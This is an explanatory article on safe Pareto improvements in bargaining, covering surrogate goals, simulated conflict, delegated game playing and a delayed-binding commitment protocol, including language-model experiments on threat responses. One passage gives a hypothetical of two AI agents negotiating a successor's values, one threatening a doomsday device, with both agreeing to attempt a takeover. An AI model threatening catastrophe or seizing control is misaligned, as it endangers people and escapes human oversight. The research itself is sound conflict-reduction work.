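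If the two threats are equally good for Alice, she has no reason to switch. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, therefore describes a version in which the agent cares slightly more about the surrogate goal than about the original one. Alice also has to believe that the agent really has this goal. If she suspects it will ignore threats to burn money, she will go back to threatening Bob's business.

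Oesterheld and colleagues tried to produce this behaviour in language models. Each of their 101 scenarios contained an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. They checked whether a model gave in to the second as often as it had originally given in to the first. Further training worked well, and so did a method in which the model detects a threat to burn money, rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and answers the rewritten version without seeing the original. This method had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour. Explaining the goal in the prompt worked badly. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old and could only give in or refuse. The researchers did not test whether threateners would switch to burning money.

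*Simulated conflict* is another kind of safe Pareto improvement. Two sides bargain exactly as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Suppose two countries both claim a territory worth 100, the first would win a war 60 percent of the time, and war would do 30 worth of damage to each. Fighting is then worth 30 to the first country and 10 to the second. A simulated war, or a lottery with the same odds, is worth 60 to the first and 40 to the second. Both countries must trust the odds or the simulation, which is difficult if each suspects the other of exaggerating its strength.

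The fallback doesn't have to be peaceful. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AI agents are negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands a 50 percent share, and the other demands 80 percent and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. They could agree that if their demands clash, both will attempt a takeover without using the device.

### What Oesterheld and Conitzer proved

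Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) made the idea precise in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. In their main example, Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that contains oil, and each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. Since an armed country can invade an unarmed one, having an army is better whatever the other country does. By default both representatives will raise armies, and if both also demand the desert, there will be a war.

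The countries can instead tell their representatives to raise no army and to act as if a clash of unarmed demands were as bad as a war. The table gives Aliceland's payoff first.

| Choices | With armies | Without armies, as the representatives value it | Without armies, as the countries value it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Aliceland demands, Bobbesia refrains | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
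| Aliceland refrains, Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same payoffs with and without armies, so they should make the same choices. If they would have gone to war, they now make clashing demands without armies, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. Nobody has to estimate how likely the war was. Each country's instruction must apply only if the other gives a matching one, because otherwise one could send an army against an unarmed neighbour.

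Players can tell their representatives to play a different game, *G*′, instead of the original game, *G*. *G*′ may omit some of *G*'s options and assign different values to the outcomes. It is a safe Pareto improvement on *G* if every player is certain to do at least as well as in *G*, judged by her original preferences. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove the general result that **this holds if and only if a Pareto-improving outcome correspondence links the two games**. An outcome correspondence lists, for each outcome the representatives might reach in *G*, the outcomes they might then reach in *G*′. It is Pareto-improving if every listed outcome is at least as good for every player as the original one.

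To find such a rule, the players need to make assumptions about their representatives, and Oesterheld and Conitzer make two. First, representatives never choose an option if another is better whatever the other side does, and deleting such options doesn't change how they play. Second, once those options are gone, representatives play games with the same structure in the same way. Under these assumptions, the instruction to raise no army is a safe Pareto improvement. If there was any chance of war, the improvement is also strict, meaning that someone may end up better off.

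They also show that players can reach any safe Pareto improvement in equilibrium by submitting programs that read each other's code, provided the default gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on her. The players might still not choose the improvement. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls one reason for this a "justification gap". The improvement is better than letting the representatives play *G* as usual, but one country might prefer some third policy to both.

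The desert example works because the representatives act on the false values. If the countries' leaders negotiated in person, they would know that a clash of unarmed demands was harmless, and both would make demands. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) study arrangements that keep the penalty for clashing demands real. The players commit in advance to actions and payments that depend on which symbolic moves they then write down.

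In their version of chicken, each driver loses 9 in a crash, and every other outcome gives the two of them a total of 6. If both write "dare", they don't crash. They take the 6 and pay 24 to an outsider, which leaves each with −9, the same as in a crash, so they have no reason to dare more often. They gain because the outsider pays them in advance for the right to the 24. If each driver dares one time in six, that right is worth 24 × 1/36, or two thirds of a unit, which the drivers can share.

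Safe Pareto improvements don't exist in every game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine options per player. About 6 percent of them had the kind of improvement in the desert example. Symbolic moves combined with payments between the players raised the share to about 46 percent.

### Why the other side may not go along

A bargainer may demand more if conflict becomes less damaging. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* illustrates this with an AI called Clippy, which is confident that its opponent, Friendly, would back down from a damaging conflict. If Clippy agrees to a procedure that limits the damage, Friendly has less reason to back down and may demand more, so Clippy refuses.

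Friendly can promise to make the same demand whether or not Clippy takes part. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this *participation independence*. It also considers a stricter promise, *foreknowledge independence*, under which Friendly makes the demand it would have made had it known in advance that Clippy would refuse. If Friendly demands 60 percent whatever Clippy does, but would have asked for only 50 percent had it known that Clippy would refuse, it keeps the first promise but breaks the second.

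Either promise is hard to check because it concerns a demand that Friendly would have made in other circumstances. Surrogate goals may avoid some of this difficulty, since the other side might only need to verify that the representative has the new goal and full control of the negotiation. The order still matters, because if Bob fixes his demands before giving his agent the surrogate goal, he knows that threats won't hurt him and is free to ask for too much.

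DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players who submit programs will prefer to include a fallback if they are certain that nobody will bargain harder against them for doing so. In their meeting example, two programs that insist on different slots could fall back on the third slot, which gives each owner 1 instead of nothing. To avoid disagreement over which fallback to use, each program can list several acceptable ones, and the programs choose from those on both lists. Under similar assumptions, each player gets at least her worst payoff among the outcomes where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. In the meeting example, that minimum is the 1 she would have got by giving in.

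The Center on Long-Term Risk is less sure of the assumption that nobody will bargain harder. A player who avoids studying his opponent closely may know only that she uses safe Pareto improvements, and may therefore demand more from everyone who uses them. The Center also says the published program offers its fallback too freely, so a rival has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. The Center expects a conditional offer to fix this but has not yet confirmed it formally.

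Safe Pareto improvements don't require acausal reasoning if commitments are visible and binding. A causal decision theorist then has an ordinary reason to instruct her representative in ways that will affect the other side's behavior. Without enforcement, the loser of a simulated war is in the same position as the hitchhiker at the cash machine. In the example above, fighting would still be worth 10 to the second country after it lost the lottery, so a causal decision theorist leading it would go to war. An updateless decision theorist might hand over the territory if the first country had agreed to the lottery only because it foresaw that she would.

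### Delaying when commitments take effect

A bargainer could add an escape clause, such as "I demand 60 percent unless you have made an incompatible commitment". But as the Center on Long-Term Risk points out, this gives her rival a reason to demand more. A delayed-binding protocol deals with this by giving the escape clause only to whoever commits second.

The protocol needs an institution that records the time of each commitment and enforces it, perhaps a blockchain or an international body. It has three basic rules:

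1. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, which nobody can shorten.
2. Before the delay ends, the player submits a sealed decision to keep the commitment or withdraw it, and reveals the decision afterwards. Anyone who learns it early can cancel the commitment.
3. A player's decision may depend on another player's decision only if the other player's commitment becomes binding first.

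Suppose Alice and Bob are playing chicken. A crash is worth −100 to each, going straight while the other swerves is worth 10, and swerving alone is worth −20. Alice commits to going straight after one second, and Bob, who hasn't noticed, makes the same commitment a second later. If commitments were binding immediately, they would crash. Under the protocol, each commitment becomes binding only after a one-minute delay, and Bob can submit the decision "withdraw if Alice keeps hers". Alice can't use such a clause because her commitment becomes binding first. She keeps it, so Bob withdraws his and swerves.

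A fourth rule lets them improve on this result. Bob may let Alice's decision depend on a commitment he makes later, though she can reject the offer. He might offer to stop if she does, declare publicly that she is the tougher driver, and pay her 1. Alice then gets 11 instead of 10, and Bob gets −1 instead of −20.

Players still benefit from committing first under the protocol, but it is meant to confine the race to the first few seconds and leave time to repair the results. Without the fixed delay, players would also race to make their commitments binding. If they could submit their sealed decisions immediately, they would race to do that too, because a quick submission would suggest that they had no intention of withdrawing. The institution therefore has to refuse early submissions.

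The fourth rule can start another contest near the deadline. Alice may keep rejecting Bob's offers, hoping for a better one, until he has no time left to make another. The institution could set a cutoff for offers, but the last offer would then be an ultimatum, and Alice would again have to decide how unfair a deal to accept.

Some players will also look for ways around the rules. Alice could announce that she will never withdraw and pay a reliable agent to submit the sealed decision for her. Nobody else could prove what the agent submitted, but people who trusted the agent would believe her. Bob could decline to use his escape clause and go straight, either hoping that Alice would back down or wanting a reputation for ruthlessness.

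The biggest obstacle is probably getting players to adopt the protocol. Anyone who can bind himself outside it avoids the delay, so it works only if outside commitments are less convincing or harder to make. Other players could penalise people who make them, but each would rather someone else did it. Players who already have an advantage in making ruthless commitments have the least reason to join.

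A causal decision theorist can use the protocol, since it relies only on a public record and enforceable commitments. It helps less when players can predict each other, because it orders commitments by when players publish them, not by when they settled on their policies. Suppose Alice publishes first, but Bob resolved long ago never to use an escape clause. If Alice can foresee this, she has to withdraw, even though the rules were supposed to favour her. If she made the same resolution without considering his, both keep their commitments and crash.
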